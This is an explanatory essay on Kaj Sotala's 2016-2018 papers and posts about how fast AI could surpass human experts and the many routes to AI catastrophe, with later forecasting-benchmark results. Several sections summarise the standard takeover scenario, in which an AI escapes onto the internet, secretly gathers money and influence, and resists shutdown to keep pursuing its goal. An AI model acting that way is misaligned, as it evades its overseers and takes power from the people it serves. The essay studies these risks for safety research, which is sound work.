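# Kaj Sotala on Rapid Superintelligence and the Many Routes to AI Catastrophe, 2016 to 2018

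## The debate Sotala joined, and what Sotala wrote

Kaj Sotala is a Finnish writer and former researcher on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the broad range of cognitive tasks that humans can. In a 2017 paper, Sotala asked how far and how quickly AI could surpass human ability. In a 2018 book chapter, Sotala asked how many ways AI could grow powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. From 2016 on, Sotala also wrote several blog posts that prepared for or summarized these two works.

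In 2010 Sotala was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the safety of advanced AI. *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (Sotala, 2010) lists advantages that an AI might have over people, such as faster hardware, freedom from human biases and the ability to copy itself. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued online in 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, and the book that later collected their debate included a summary by Sotala. Sotala's list of *Academic Papers* includes a 2015 master's thesis in computer science at the University of Helsinki, about a game for teaching Bayesian networks. *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project, with a recommended grant of $20,000, on whether AI systems could learn concepts the way people do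 and so come to understand human values. Sotala has since left the field and now gives "emotion coach and Substack writer" as the day job in a forum profile.

The 2017 paper and the 2018 chapter both come from Sotala's time at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). FRI was a small group within the Effective Altruism Foundation, which had earlier coordinated the effective altruism movement in German-speaking countries. According to the EA Forum's entry on the *Center on Long-Term Risk*, FRI began in July 2013. It became the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old name had come to seem "confusing and grandiose" for what the group did, and that its work now centred on risks of astronomical suffering. Sotala wrote about those risks in a separate 2017 paper with Lukas Gloor, but the works discussed here concern how AI could gain power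 over people.

### The standard scenario

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped most of the discussion that Sotala joined. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that outperforms everyone at chess, or even at all of mathematics, does not qualify. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) reduces the book's argument to two steps, that an AGI could become superintelligent and that superintelligence would enable it to take over the world.

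The argument usually comes with a story in which a research group builds an AI that becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. It designs a smarter successor, which designs a smarter one still, and this "intelligence explosion" produces an AI far more capable than humans. The AI escapes onto the internet, secretly gathers money and influence, and strikes only when people can no longer stop it. By then it has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder dominate the world completely.

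If the AI's goal leaves out human welfare, it can do the damage in this story without hating anyone. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give the usual reason, which they take from Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and an AI cannot pursue its goal once someone has switched it off. An AI that pursues its goal efficiently therefore has reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever the goal is.

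Writers on AI call its rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability a "takeoff". A soft takeoff is gradual, so people can keep intervening, while in a hard takeoff the AI gains ability too fast for people to respond. Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel, whose 2007 definitions Sotala adopts, had in mind a hard takeoff lasting months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy allowed somewhat longer, because even a few years might leave society too little time to react.

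In the 2018 chapter, which also exists in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), Sotala allows that an AI might progress gradually for a long time before it reaches some critical level and a hard takeoff begins. Years of slow improvement are therefore weak evidence against a hard takeoff later.

Not everyone around Sotala thought a hard takeoff likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay on the institute's website, Tomasik expected a soft takeoff, in which many sectors of society adapt together as AI advances step by step, but did not rule out a harder one.

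### Two complaints

Sotala set out to answer two quite different complaints about the standard scenario, one in each of the two main works.

The 2017 paper addresses an argument made by Monica Anderson in a 2010 magazine article and by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, in a 2016 blog post. Both held that the world is too complex for any intellect to foresee very far, and that this limits what intelligence can achieve. Sotala's draft of September 2016, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes Lawrence at length. Lawrence argues that an exact simulation of the world becomes exponentially more complex the further ahead it runs, so forecasts have to simplify it. Simplifying introduces errors, which accumulate until, past some horizon, they overwhelm the forecast. More computing power does not help much beyond that point. Since good decisions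 depend on foreseeing their consequences, Lawrence concludes that intelligent decisions are fundamentally limited as well.

Weather is the standard example. Forecasters have few measurements compared with the number of ways in which the atmosphere can vary, and small errors in the starting data grow. A line of algebra shows how severe the problem can be. Suppose an initial error ε grows over time t as ε·e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth, and suppose the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ. The forecast then lasts for a time

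T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε).

Because of the logarithm, even much better measurements extend the forecast only slightly. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise add only about twenty days. Similar limits on predicting human societies would matter for the takeover story, because a secret plan to overpower humanity has to anticipate how a great many people and institutions will react. In the revised manuscript of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that such limits would apply but disputes that humans are anywhere near them.

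The other complaint is that the story depends on several events all occurring, and the 2018 chapter is the fullest reply to it. In the first of the *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* posts, Sotala describes critics who see a chain of required events: the AI escapes containment, then becomes powerful enough to take over the world, and does so quickly and without anyone noticing. Each uncertain step makes the outcome less likely. If five steps each have an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, the whole story has about a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it has about a 3 percent chance.

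In the 2018 summary post, Sotala says that the critics "correctly" object to very specific scenarios with "lots of burdensome details". The chapter disputes what they conclude from this. According to Sotala, critics find one premise they can reject and then dismiss the whole analysis as fatally flawed. That conclusion follows only if there is no other way for things to go wrong.

Sotala compares the work to computer security, where the expert Bruce Schneier speaks of a "security mindset", the habit of looking at a system and asking how an attacker would break it. Blocking one line of attack does not make a system secure. Yet by Sotala's account, only Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, in a 2017 paper, had tried to systematically lay out the factors that could lead to an AI catastrophe.

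### The works in order

The scenarios predate both replies and come from the survey that Sotala wrote with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The survey began as a MIRI technical report in 2013. *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, published the finished version online in December 2014 and in a 2015 volume. Bostrom's book came out too late for Sotala and Yampolskiy to take proper account of it, so they relied on earlier writing.

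Sotala and Yampolskiy give two reasons to expect danger. The first is gradual automation. Businesses automate work because machines are cheaper and faster and make fewer mistakes, and an AGI that could learn any job would strengthen that incentive. As people come to rely on such systems, they hand over more and more decisions, until the systems become very difficult to replace even if they no longer serve their owners. The second reason is that AGIs could suddenly become far more numerous or far more intelligent. Either could lead to what Sotala and Yampolskiy call a catastrophic risk, one that might do serious damage to human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths.

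Most of the survey's 33 pages are about remedies. The authors sort the proposals into actions for society, external constraints on an AGI, and ways to make an AGI safe by design. Their preferred options for the medium term include regulation and confining AGIs. For the long term, they see most promise in systems that learn human values and in human-like architectures. Sotala's later work mostly leaves remedies aside and returns to the survey's opening question of how the danger could arise.

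The later works appeared in this order:

- In April 2016 Sotala began the blog series *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. The opening post asks how an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity and takes four scenarios from the survey, three sudden and one gradual. Follow-up posts ask how an AI could become free to act on its own, and whether there would be one powerful AI or several.
- In the draft paper of September 2016 Sotala asks how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how much time and how many resources that would take.
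- In January 2017 Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI scenarios: Individual or collective takeoff?*, considers the argument that no single AI could outgrow the whole of human society, and asks whether a community of AIs trading with one another still could.
- Later in 2017 *Physica Scripta* published the revised paper, which puts the same two questions as the draft.
- In February 2018 Sotala summarized the forthcoming chapter in a blog post, which asks what the usual focus on a single superintelligence leaves out.
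- In the chapter itself, "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk", Sotala asks by which routes AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

The chapter is number 22 of 28 in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), a collection that Yampolskiy edited. WorldCat dates the electronic edition to 2019, but the correct year is 2018, which is the year in both the publisher's copyright date and the British Library's record. A listing on the site ODBMS gives the exact date as 23 August 2018.

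The draft of the 2017 paper is still online and makes bolder claims than the revised manuscript, which is the version to judge the argument by. In the draft's abstract, Sotala wrote that the limits of prediction hardly seem to cap AI's abilities in any meaningful way, and that it remained plausible for AI systems to become major or even dominant actors within "mere days or weeks". The revised abstract contains neither statement. In it, Sotala concludes only that AI could "still substantially improve on human intelligence", and he adds in the introduction that a fairly quick rise to significant real-world capability "cannot be ruled out". The revision also has a new section on what "capability" means.

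### How the two main works fit together

In the chapter, Sotala lists the 2017 paper with the work of Yudkowsky and Bostrom as one of several studies of hard takeoff. Hard takeoff gets so much attention because it leaves people the fewest chances to correct a development that has gone wrong. But Sotala warns that focusing on it too much can hide the fact that an AI can become dangerous without one.

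Sotala defended the possibility of one fast route to danger in the paper, and argued in the chapter that the danger does not depend on that route. A reader who sides with Lawrence and thinks that the limits of prediction rule out a sudden leap has an answer to the paper, but still has to deal with the chapter's other scenarios. Companies and governments might hand control to AI systems a little at a time, or an AI far short of superintelligence might do enormous harm through a single ability such as cyberwarfare. Accepting the paper does not commit anyone to thinking a hard takeoff likely, because Sotala argued only that it is possible and gave no probability in the abstract or the introduction.

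Both works also focus much more on what AI could do than on what it would try to do. In the chapter, Sotala divides the usual case for AI risk into the claim that AI could become capable of serious harm and the claim that it might act on values that conflict with humanity's. Sotala examines the first claim and refers readers to Barrett and Baum for a model of the second. The chapter covers an AI's values mainly because they affect how capable the AI would have to be before it made sense for it to turn against people.

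## How far AI could surpass human experts

If prediction has limits, how much room is left above the best human experts? In 2017 AI research had no precise theory of how minds gain abilities, so Sotala started from the psychology of human experts and asked which of their limits an AI would share. The argument comes down to six premises:

1. To be more capable is to need less data to learn which actions best further one's goals.
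2. Prediction has limits, but nothing shows that humans are close to them.
3. Human expertise depends on mental representations, learned structures that let an expert see what matters in a situation and what to do. AI would rely on similar structures, which Sotala calls "models".
4. Experts also simulate events in their heads, and a small working memory keeps these simulations simple. AI could run larger ones, and several at once.
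5. A better learner can find patterns that people miss, so some events that people cannot predict would become predictable.
6. The constraints on human intelligence are largely biological, and within the human range more intelligence keeps bringing gains.

Sotala concludes that there is a reasonable chance AI could substantially outperform humans in many domains. In the draft, Sotala also wrote that AI might master domains "currently too hard for humans". That phrase does not appear in the revised abstract or introduction, but premise 5 still contains a more cautious version of the idea.

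### Intelligence as prediction

The first premise comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also gave it a mathematical form. An agent acts in steps, and after each action it receives an observation and a reward. Its intelligence is

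Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

The agent does not know at first which environment it is in. It gets less reward while it is finding out which actions work, so a fast learner scores higher than a slow one. Sotala uses this to connect achieving goals with learning from little data. He recasts the question "How much more capable can AIs become?" as how much better than humans they could be at predicting which actions work from small amounts of data.

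Bostrom distinguishes minds that are merely faster or more numerous than ours from minds that are better in quality. Sotala's definition refers to minds that are better in quality. For example, some animals cannot acquire human skills even with intensive training, because they see what a human learner would see but cannot make the same use of it.

### The limits of prediction

On this definition, Neil Lawrence's objection about prediction is an objection to superhuman capability itself. As Sotala restates it, the data and reasoning needed for a prediction grow exponentially the further ahead one looks. In the weather example, where errors double every two days, forecasting one more month ahead requires initial measurements about 33,000 times as precise. Likewise, a planner who allows for ten possible developments at each of six steps has a million sequences to consider, and every extra step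 multiplies that number by ten.

Sotala replies that a limit above human ability could be just above or very far above it, and that the objection gives no way to tell which.

Sotala also argues that a capable AI would not need to foresee how its whole plan will unfold, while agreeing with critics that no AI could prepare for every contingency the way fictional masterminds do. Expert players of most games cannot work out a winning strategy before the first move either. They beat novices by responding better as the game develops. This weakens the critics' objection considerably, since a planner who can revise every day needs only short forecasts. The argument is weaker when an early mistake is irreversible, such as a failed move that alerts people to a secret plan.

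### What experts learn

This shows only that there might be room above human ability. To argue that there is, Sotala turns to research on expertise, especially by the psychologist Gary Klein. Novices often choose badly even when they weigh their options carefully, because they do not know which facts matter. In Klein's model of "recognition-primed" decisions, an expert recognizes the situation as a familiar type, such as a garage fire, and so knows which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next and how people usually respond.

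Klein's best-known example is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-story house, with little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The fire was in a basement he did not know about. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview he could explain that the room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire and too quiet for so much heat, and that the water should have worked. He had compared the scene with many fires he remembered without noticing that he was doing so.

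When a situation doesn't match anything familiar, the expert has to simulate it. A firefighter might imagine attaching a rescue harness at several points on a trapped person's body and judge which would put dangerous force on the body.

People build these representations by practice, and practice works only with feedback. James Shanteau's 1992 survey of professions, which Sotala reproduces, lists weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots among those who perform well, and clinical psychologists, stock brokers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right. An intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never learn whether the analysis was right.

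Some domains also offer little to learn. Klein trusted expert intuition and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distrusted it, but they agreed in a joint 2009 paper on when it deserves trust. The domain must have high *validity*, meaning stable links between observable cues and later events, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those links. They rated medicine and firefighting as fairly valid, and predicting individual share prices or long-term political events as having almost no validity. Poker and warfare are valid but uncertain, because good play improves the odds without guaranteeing a win. Sotala adds in a footnote, citing Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, that people can predict geopolitical events up to about a year ahead with reasonable accuracy, but that their accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years.

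Extending the argument from people to machines is an assumption. Like experts, deep learning systems learn for themselves which features of the data matter. In the draft, Sotala saw "a strong reason" to expect AI to develop roughly human-like representations. In the revised paper, Sotala grants that the models in existing systems were much more limited than human ones and that future models may differ from ours. These concessions don't undermine the argument, because Sotala wants to show only that models about as good as an expert's would be enough for superhuman ability once an AI combined them with its other advantages.

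### Larger simulations

The main evidence for the fourth premise comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest associated with Tetlock. Participants gave probabilities on questions such as whether Greece would still be in the EU on 1 June 2012. Tetlock called the most accurate participants "superforecasters". They had no special expertise on most of the questions.

Sotala reports the forecasters' accuracy as Brier scores, where lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened scores 2(1 − p)². A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50 percent forecast scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, roughly what they would have scored by always giving the true outcome 65 percent and 57 percent respectively. Sotala gives the superforecasters' score at the end of the second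 year as 0.07, equivalent to about 81 percent, citing Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014). Some of that improvement could reflect easier questions, and Sotala gives no second-year score for the other participants.

The result most relevant to Lawrence's objection is that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

A more famous claim is that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. Sotala repeats it but warns that no official figures exist. The claim comes from the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, who heard from a participant in the project that superforecasters did about 30 percent better than the average analyst. The intelligence agencies neither confirmed nor denied this, but Tetlock believes it.

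Bill Flack, one of the superforecasters, had to estimate whether tests would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after several years. He then listed the ways it could have got there: Israel or a Palestinian rival might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. For each possibility, he asked what else would have to be true.

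Sotala thinks an AI could do the same on a larger scale. It could start a separate process for each possibility, while a main process kept track of the whole question and combined the findings. Human teams already gain from dividing up the work. They beat comparable individuals by 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. They did this even though each member had to read much of the same material and could share it only as fast as people write and read.

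The other expected gain is in working memory. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, whereas people's mental simulations, according to Klein, rarely involve more than about three causes and six steps. Superforecasters discussed many more considerations than that, but one of them, weighing whether Saudi Arabia would support cuts in oil production, concluded that the question "felt no-ish, 80%". Sotala takes this as a sign that they could not combine all the factors in one explicit model that they could inspect and correct.

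According to the objection, a better forecast requires exponentially more variables. Sotala thinks this is not always true, because superforecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors than other forecasters did. In another of Klein's examples, a professor predicted the course of Poland's move to a market economy fairly well from inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Weaker experts named only the first two and otherwise relied on ideology.

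This evidence shows that the average participant was well short of the limit, but not how far short the superforecasters were, which is the gap an AI would have to exploit. Human working memory is also unlike computer memory, where one can simply add more chips. Sotala notes that differences between people may come from how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information.

### Patterns that people miss

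Whether a domain is predictable depends partly on who is predicting. Sotala points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorological theory showed forecasters which cues to look at. The critics themselves cited weather as a system with hard limits on prediction. According to *Save 2050* (2026), machine-learning models now beat traditional numerical forecasts of global weather at medium range, at negligible running cost. These models make better use of the time before errors take over, but they have not removed the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast.

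Sotala suggests that the behaviour of individual people could become more predictable in the same way. A 2015 study by Wu Youyou and colleagues found that software could judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. In an earlier study, men who liked a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual, a link experts would be unlikely to guess. Sotala stresses how little data and intelligence these predictions took. But a personality profile describes general tendencies, and predicting what someone will do on a particular day is much harder.

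Even an AI will be unable to predict some events. Superforecasters showed no ability to foresee shocks like the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tetlock and Gardner argue that the consequences of such a shock are easier to predict once it has happened, for instance whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. An AI that knows a lot about how people react might predict those consequences better than anyone, but be no better than anyone else at foreseeing the shock itself.

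The fifth premise therefore holds where useful cues exist and people have overlooked them. Where small causes grow chaotically into large effects, there may be no stable cues to find, in which case a better learner would gain little. Nobody knows how much of human affairs falls into each category.

### Beyond the human range

Sotala lists several constraints on brains that have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. The birth canal limits head size, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Neurons signal slowly and somewhat unreliably, and as their number grows, wiring takes up a larger share of the space. Sotala argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at just the level these constraints allow.

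The level at which human brains stopped growing is weak evidence of where better prediction stops being worth having. Natural selection stops enlarging brains when the added intelligence no longer produces enough surviving offspring to make up for the extra food needed and the deaths in childbirth. It might therefore be no coincidence if humans were near the point where those benefits fall off, and Sotala allows that returns may have been diminishing all along. But a data centre faces neither of these constraints, and its owners want intelligence for purposes other than reproduction.

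The other support for the sixth premise is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people whom researchers identified between 1972 and 1997. These are the figures Sotala gives:

| Group | Doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | about 1% | not given | 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
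| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | not given | not given | 19% |

If ability follows a bell curve, typical members of the three gifted groups stand about 2.4, 3.0 and 3.9 standard deviations above average. By this rough calculation, the share with patents roughly triples per standard deviation, both from the first group to the second and from the second to the third, with no sign of levelling off.

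That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks humans already have all the intelligence they can use, but it is much weaker evidence about minds beyond the human range. Standard deviations measure how rare a person's ability is, not how much better that person's brain predicts, so the figures cannot show whether each added unit of intelligence brings more benefit or less. Tenure, and partly a patent, is also a prize for beating competitors, so a slight edge can bring a large reward. Some of the difference may come from schooling, money or ambition. Everyone in the study has a human brain, and Sotala claims only that the gains continue "within the human range at least".

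The case for going further therefore rests mainly on the argument about biological constraints and on what machines have done. In 2017 Sotala could point to the Go program AlphaGo, whose moves against the champion Lee Sedol struck professional players as creative and new. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. Forecasting world events is a harder test, and AI systems are now tested on it alongside the best human forecasters.

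### AI forecasters against the best humans

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated test of questions about future events, and found that expert human forecasters still beat the best language model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the test's organizers later reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. They projected that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

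In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) relayed founders' stories, as of July 2026, of AI systems that made fortunes on prediction markets. These stories are weak evidence, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to tell theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* provided better evidence the same month. It reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

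The comparison is seriously flawed because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since, as the institute acknowledges. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although the original project had found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the result, but both points are sound.

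The tournaments of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoid these problems. Ten expert forecasters selected by Metaculus, called "Pros", answer the same new questions as a team of the best AI bots, and the organizers hide the Pros' answers from the bots. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 in the newest results, from 1 December, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the individual rankings, Pros still hold the top four places, but they hold only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

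In about a year, AI went from clearly worse than a team of experts to roughly level with it. This shows that machines can match expert judgment about world events, at least over a few months, but it does not yet show the large superiority that Sotala thought possible.

The bots work much as Sotala described. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for material on each, and has several models make forecasts that another model combines. Adding more parallel forecasts does not always help. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.51 and that teams of two to ten scored around −2, while much larger teams did worse. Over the summer, Wilson reports, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. But these teams only pooled finished answers, while Sotala imagined processes that share what they learn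 as they go.

The bots' advantage also differs from the one in Sotala's definition. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a human forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the bots' judgment is still generally worse than people's. They make up for it with speed, since a model can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. They have also been trained on far more text than any person could read. They have therefore caught up with experts by using much more data, whereas Sotala measured capability by the ability to learn from less. This difference may not matter much to someone worried about what AI can do, but it means that the forecasting results don't test the kind of superiority in the first premise, even though AI has meanwhile solved open problems in mathematics.

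One result could suggest that the best forecasters, human or machine, are now close to a limit. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, which is itself a forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat that price after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. If the price already captures nearly everything predictable about these questions, more intelligence will add little, as Lawrence would expect. But the test may have too few questions to detect a small advantage, and a market price is only the pooled judgment of the people and bots who trade.

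Longer forecasts would be a better test, since Lawrence's argument is about how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the questions resolved so far are mostly the shortest-term ones, and the spring questions at Metaculus all resolved within about five months. Human accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years. Both series of tests began in 2024, so neither can yet show whether AI does any better that far ahead.

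## How quickly AI could reach superhuman ability

If AI could one day far outperform people, it matters a great deal whether that takes decades or weeks. The second question in Sotala's 2017 paper is how much time and how many resources AI would need to reach superhuman ability. He expects AI to improve on two skills, running simulations and learning patterns, and asks how fast each could grow.

### Starting with mathematics

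Larger simulations need more computing power or better algorithms. Sotala considers hardware progress hard to predict, but thinks that research that is mostly theoretical and mathematical could improve the algorithms. An AI could do that work without laboratories or factories. It could specialize first in mathematics, programming and theoretical computer science, then use those skills to write software that uses its existing hardware more efficiently.

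Sotala thought mathematics was within AI's reach. Mathematicians rely heavily on a store of procedures and known results, and on recognizing which of them suits a problem. Deep learning was already good at recognizing patterns, while the theorem-proving programs of the time could often identify valid steps but not the ones worth trying. Combining the two, he wrote, "might eventually produce systems with superhuman mathematical ability".

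Sotala then argues that better software allows moderately larger simulations, which could bring drastic gains in real-world capability. His evidence is that superforecasters could predict further ahead than other forecasters, probably without weighing vastly more factors. This is the weakest step in the argument, because superforecasters may have done better by picking more relevant factors, in which case a larger simulation would not have helped other forecasters much.

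An AI also has to learn the patterns that go into its simulations. Some people learn much faster than others from the same experience. Child prodigies, for example, reach a professional standard before adolescence, and they tend to have exceptional working memories and pay close attention to detail. Sotala also cites a study in which children learned a musical instrument faster if they already played another one. The researchers suggested that these children learned faster because reading music no longer took up their working memory. An AI with a larger working memory might master more complicated skills in one go.

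An AI might also study its experience more thoroughly than people can. Chess players improve most by studying grandmasters' games, guessing each move and working out what they missed, but they can keep this up only for a limited time. With enough computing power, an AI could study everything it observes this way. Sotala thinks it plausible that theoretical research and in-house experiments would be enough to improve AI's memory and attention. The resulting system might absorb vast datasets and also learn from "superhumanly small amounts of data".

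### The comparison with chimpanzees

Sotala uses two of Yudkowsky's points about evolution to argue that AI could improve quickly. If intelligence depended only on brain size, getting from chimpanzee to human intelligence would probably have taken much less time, because brain size responds quickly to natural selection. The brain's "algorithms" must therefore have improved too. The human brain is also only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so steady gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware. Sotala concludes that fairly limited improvements could drastically increase intelligence.

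This argument is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects hardware to hold AI back at every step. But it doesn't address how hard the better algorithms were to find, and evolution took millions of years to produce them.

There is also some doubt about what the larger brain achieved. In January 2017 Sotala discussed a book by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, who holds that a human alone is hardly more capable than a chimpanzee. Vinding argues that neither could learn to read without help, and that a tribe of thirty humans has about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. He thinks humans stand out for their greater capacity to accumulate information, especially through language. This capacity is almost useless to one person and becomes powerful only when millions cooperate. In a later essay, *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Vinding calls this advance a step from zero to one,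 which nobody can take a second time.

If Vinding is right, the brain-size argument is much weaker, because the drastic gain came mostly from culture and the larger brain only had to be good enough to get culture started. Yudkowsky was aware of the problem. The outline of his 2013 report, in *New report*, includes the question of how much of the gap to credit to greater individual intelligence and how much to a one-time change.

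The two claims are compatible because they concern different things. Vinding looks at what an isolated individual can achieve, whereas Sotala defines intelligence as the ability to learn what works from little data. A child raised among people learns language and arithmetic, but a chimpanzee raised the same way does not. By Sotala's definition, that is a large difference between individuals. But the comparison gives little reason to expect the next improvement to bring as large a gain as the one that made culture possible.

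Kosoy, an AI theorist who commented on the January 2017 post, made a different objection to Vinding. Kosoy argued that an AGI, unlike the isolated tribe, would start with all of humanity's accumulated knowledge. Kosoy added that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its size, because people communicate slowly and coordinating takes effort, and so would not be very surprised if a single AGI turned out to be more intelligent than humanity as a whole.

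### Does knowledge take too long to gather?

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2016) considers a fast takeoff unlikely. Hibbard argues that the first human-level AI will need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and will have to use them fairly efficiently to be first, which leaves little room for a sudden jump in either resources or efficiency. Intelligence also depends on knowledge, which an AI can gain only by interacting with the world. Finally, each neuron has more connections in larger mammal brains, so if AI resembles brains, adding neurons will become steadily harder.

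Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a similar case with some mathematics. Bostrom describes the speed of self-improvement as

dI/dt = O / R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If a smarter system puts more effort into improving itself, so that O = αI + β, and if R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But R might rise too, for instance because the easiest improvements come first. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is only linear.

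Benthall then asks how an AI could get better at prediction by changing itself. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to correct its starting assumptions without learning from data, and better data has to come from outside. The subtitle calls the paper a refutation of Bostrom, but in the text Benthall says this is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, which is the fairer description. As with Lawrence's limits on prediction, the existence of a limit does not show that AI is near it. Perfect calculation is so demanding that any real system has to approximate, which leaves a lot to improve.

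The point about interaction is more serious. Sotala replies that learners need feedback but can get it from records. Chess players spend more time predicting moves in published games than playing opponents. They check each prediction against the move that was played. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing itself, and an AI can study a vast number of games at once.

Computers cannot simulate people as perfectly as they can a board game, so an AI needs outside data to test its predictions about them. Sotala argues that YouTube, forums, blogs and e-mail lists already contain a huge record of how people behave, which an AI could use for these tests without talking to anyone. He thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without outside contact. Physics would probably need new experiments, but the AI might gain enough capability from the easier fields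 alone.

Language models have since provided evidence for much of this reply, because they learned about people mostly from recorded text. But records show only how people reacted to what others did. An AI planning something without precedent would still have to guess how people would react, or try it to find out.

Sotala concludes that how fast AI could surpass people "would depend on the speed at which algorithmic and hardware improvements became available". Progress "could potentially be very fast" if an AI at roughly human level needed only more of what it already had, such as larger simulations, rather than new ideas. Sotala does not settle whether that condition holds.

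### One AI or many

In the blog posts and the 2018 chapter, Sotala distinguishes several forms that a hard takeoff could take. Three of them involve a single AI:

- In a hardware overhang, computers are already much more powerful than human-level AI requires by the time someone writes the software. Its owners can then run it very fast, or in many copies, almost immediately.
- In a speed explosion, AIs design faster hardware, think faster when they run on it, and so design the next generation sooner.
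- In an intelligence explosion, as in the standard scenario, each AI designs a smarter successor.

Sotala points out that a hardware overhang could help start a speed explosion, which could then accelerate an intelligence explosion.

In a collective takeoff, by contrast, many AIs outgrow humanity together, an idea Sotala takes from the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall. A lone AI trying to improve everything about itself has to compete with an economy that is also improving, so it does better to specialize and trade. But AIs that think much faster than people would soon prefer to trade with each other. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, an hour of human work would seem to take about six weeks. Hall imagined an AI economy growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months.

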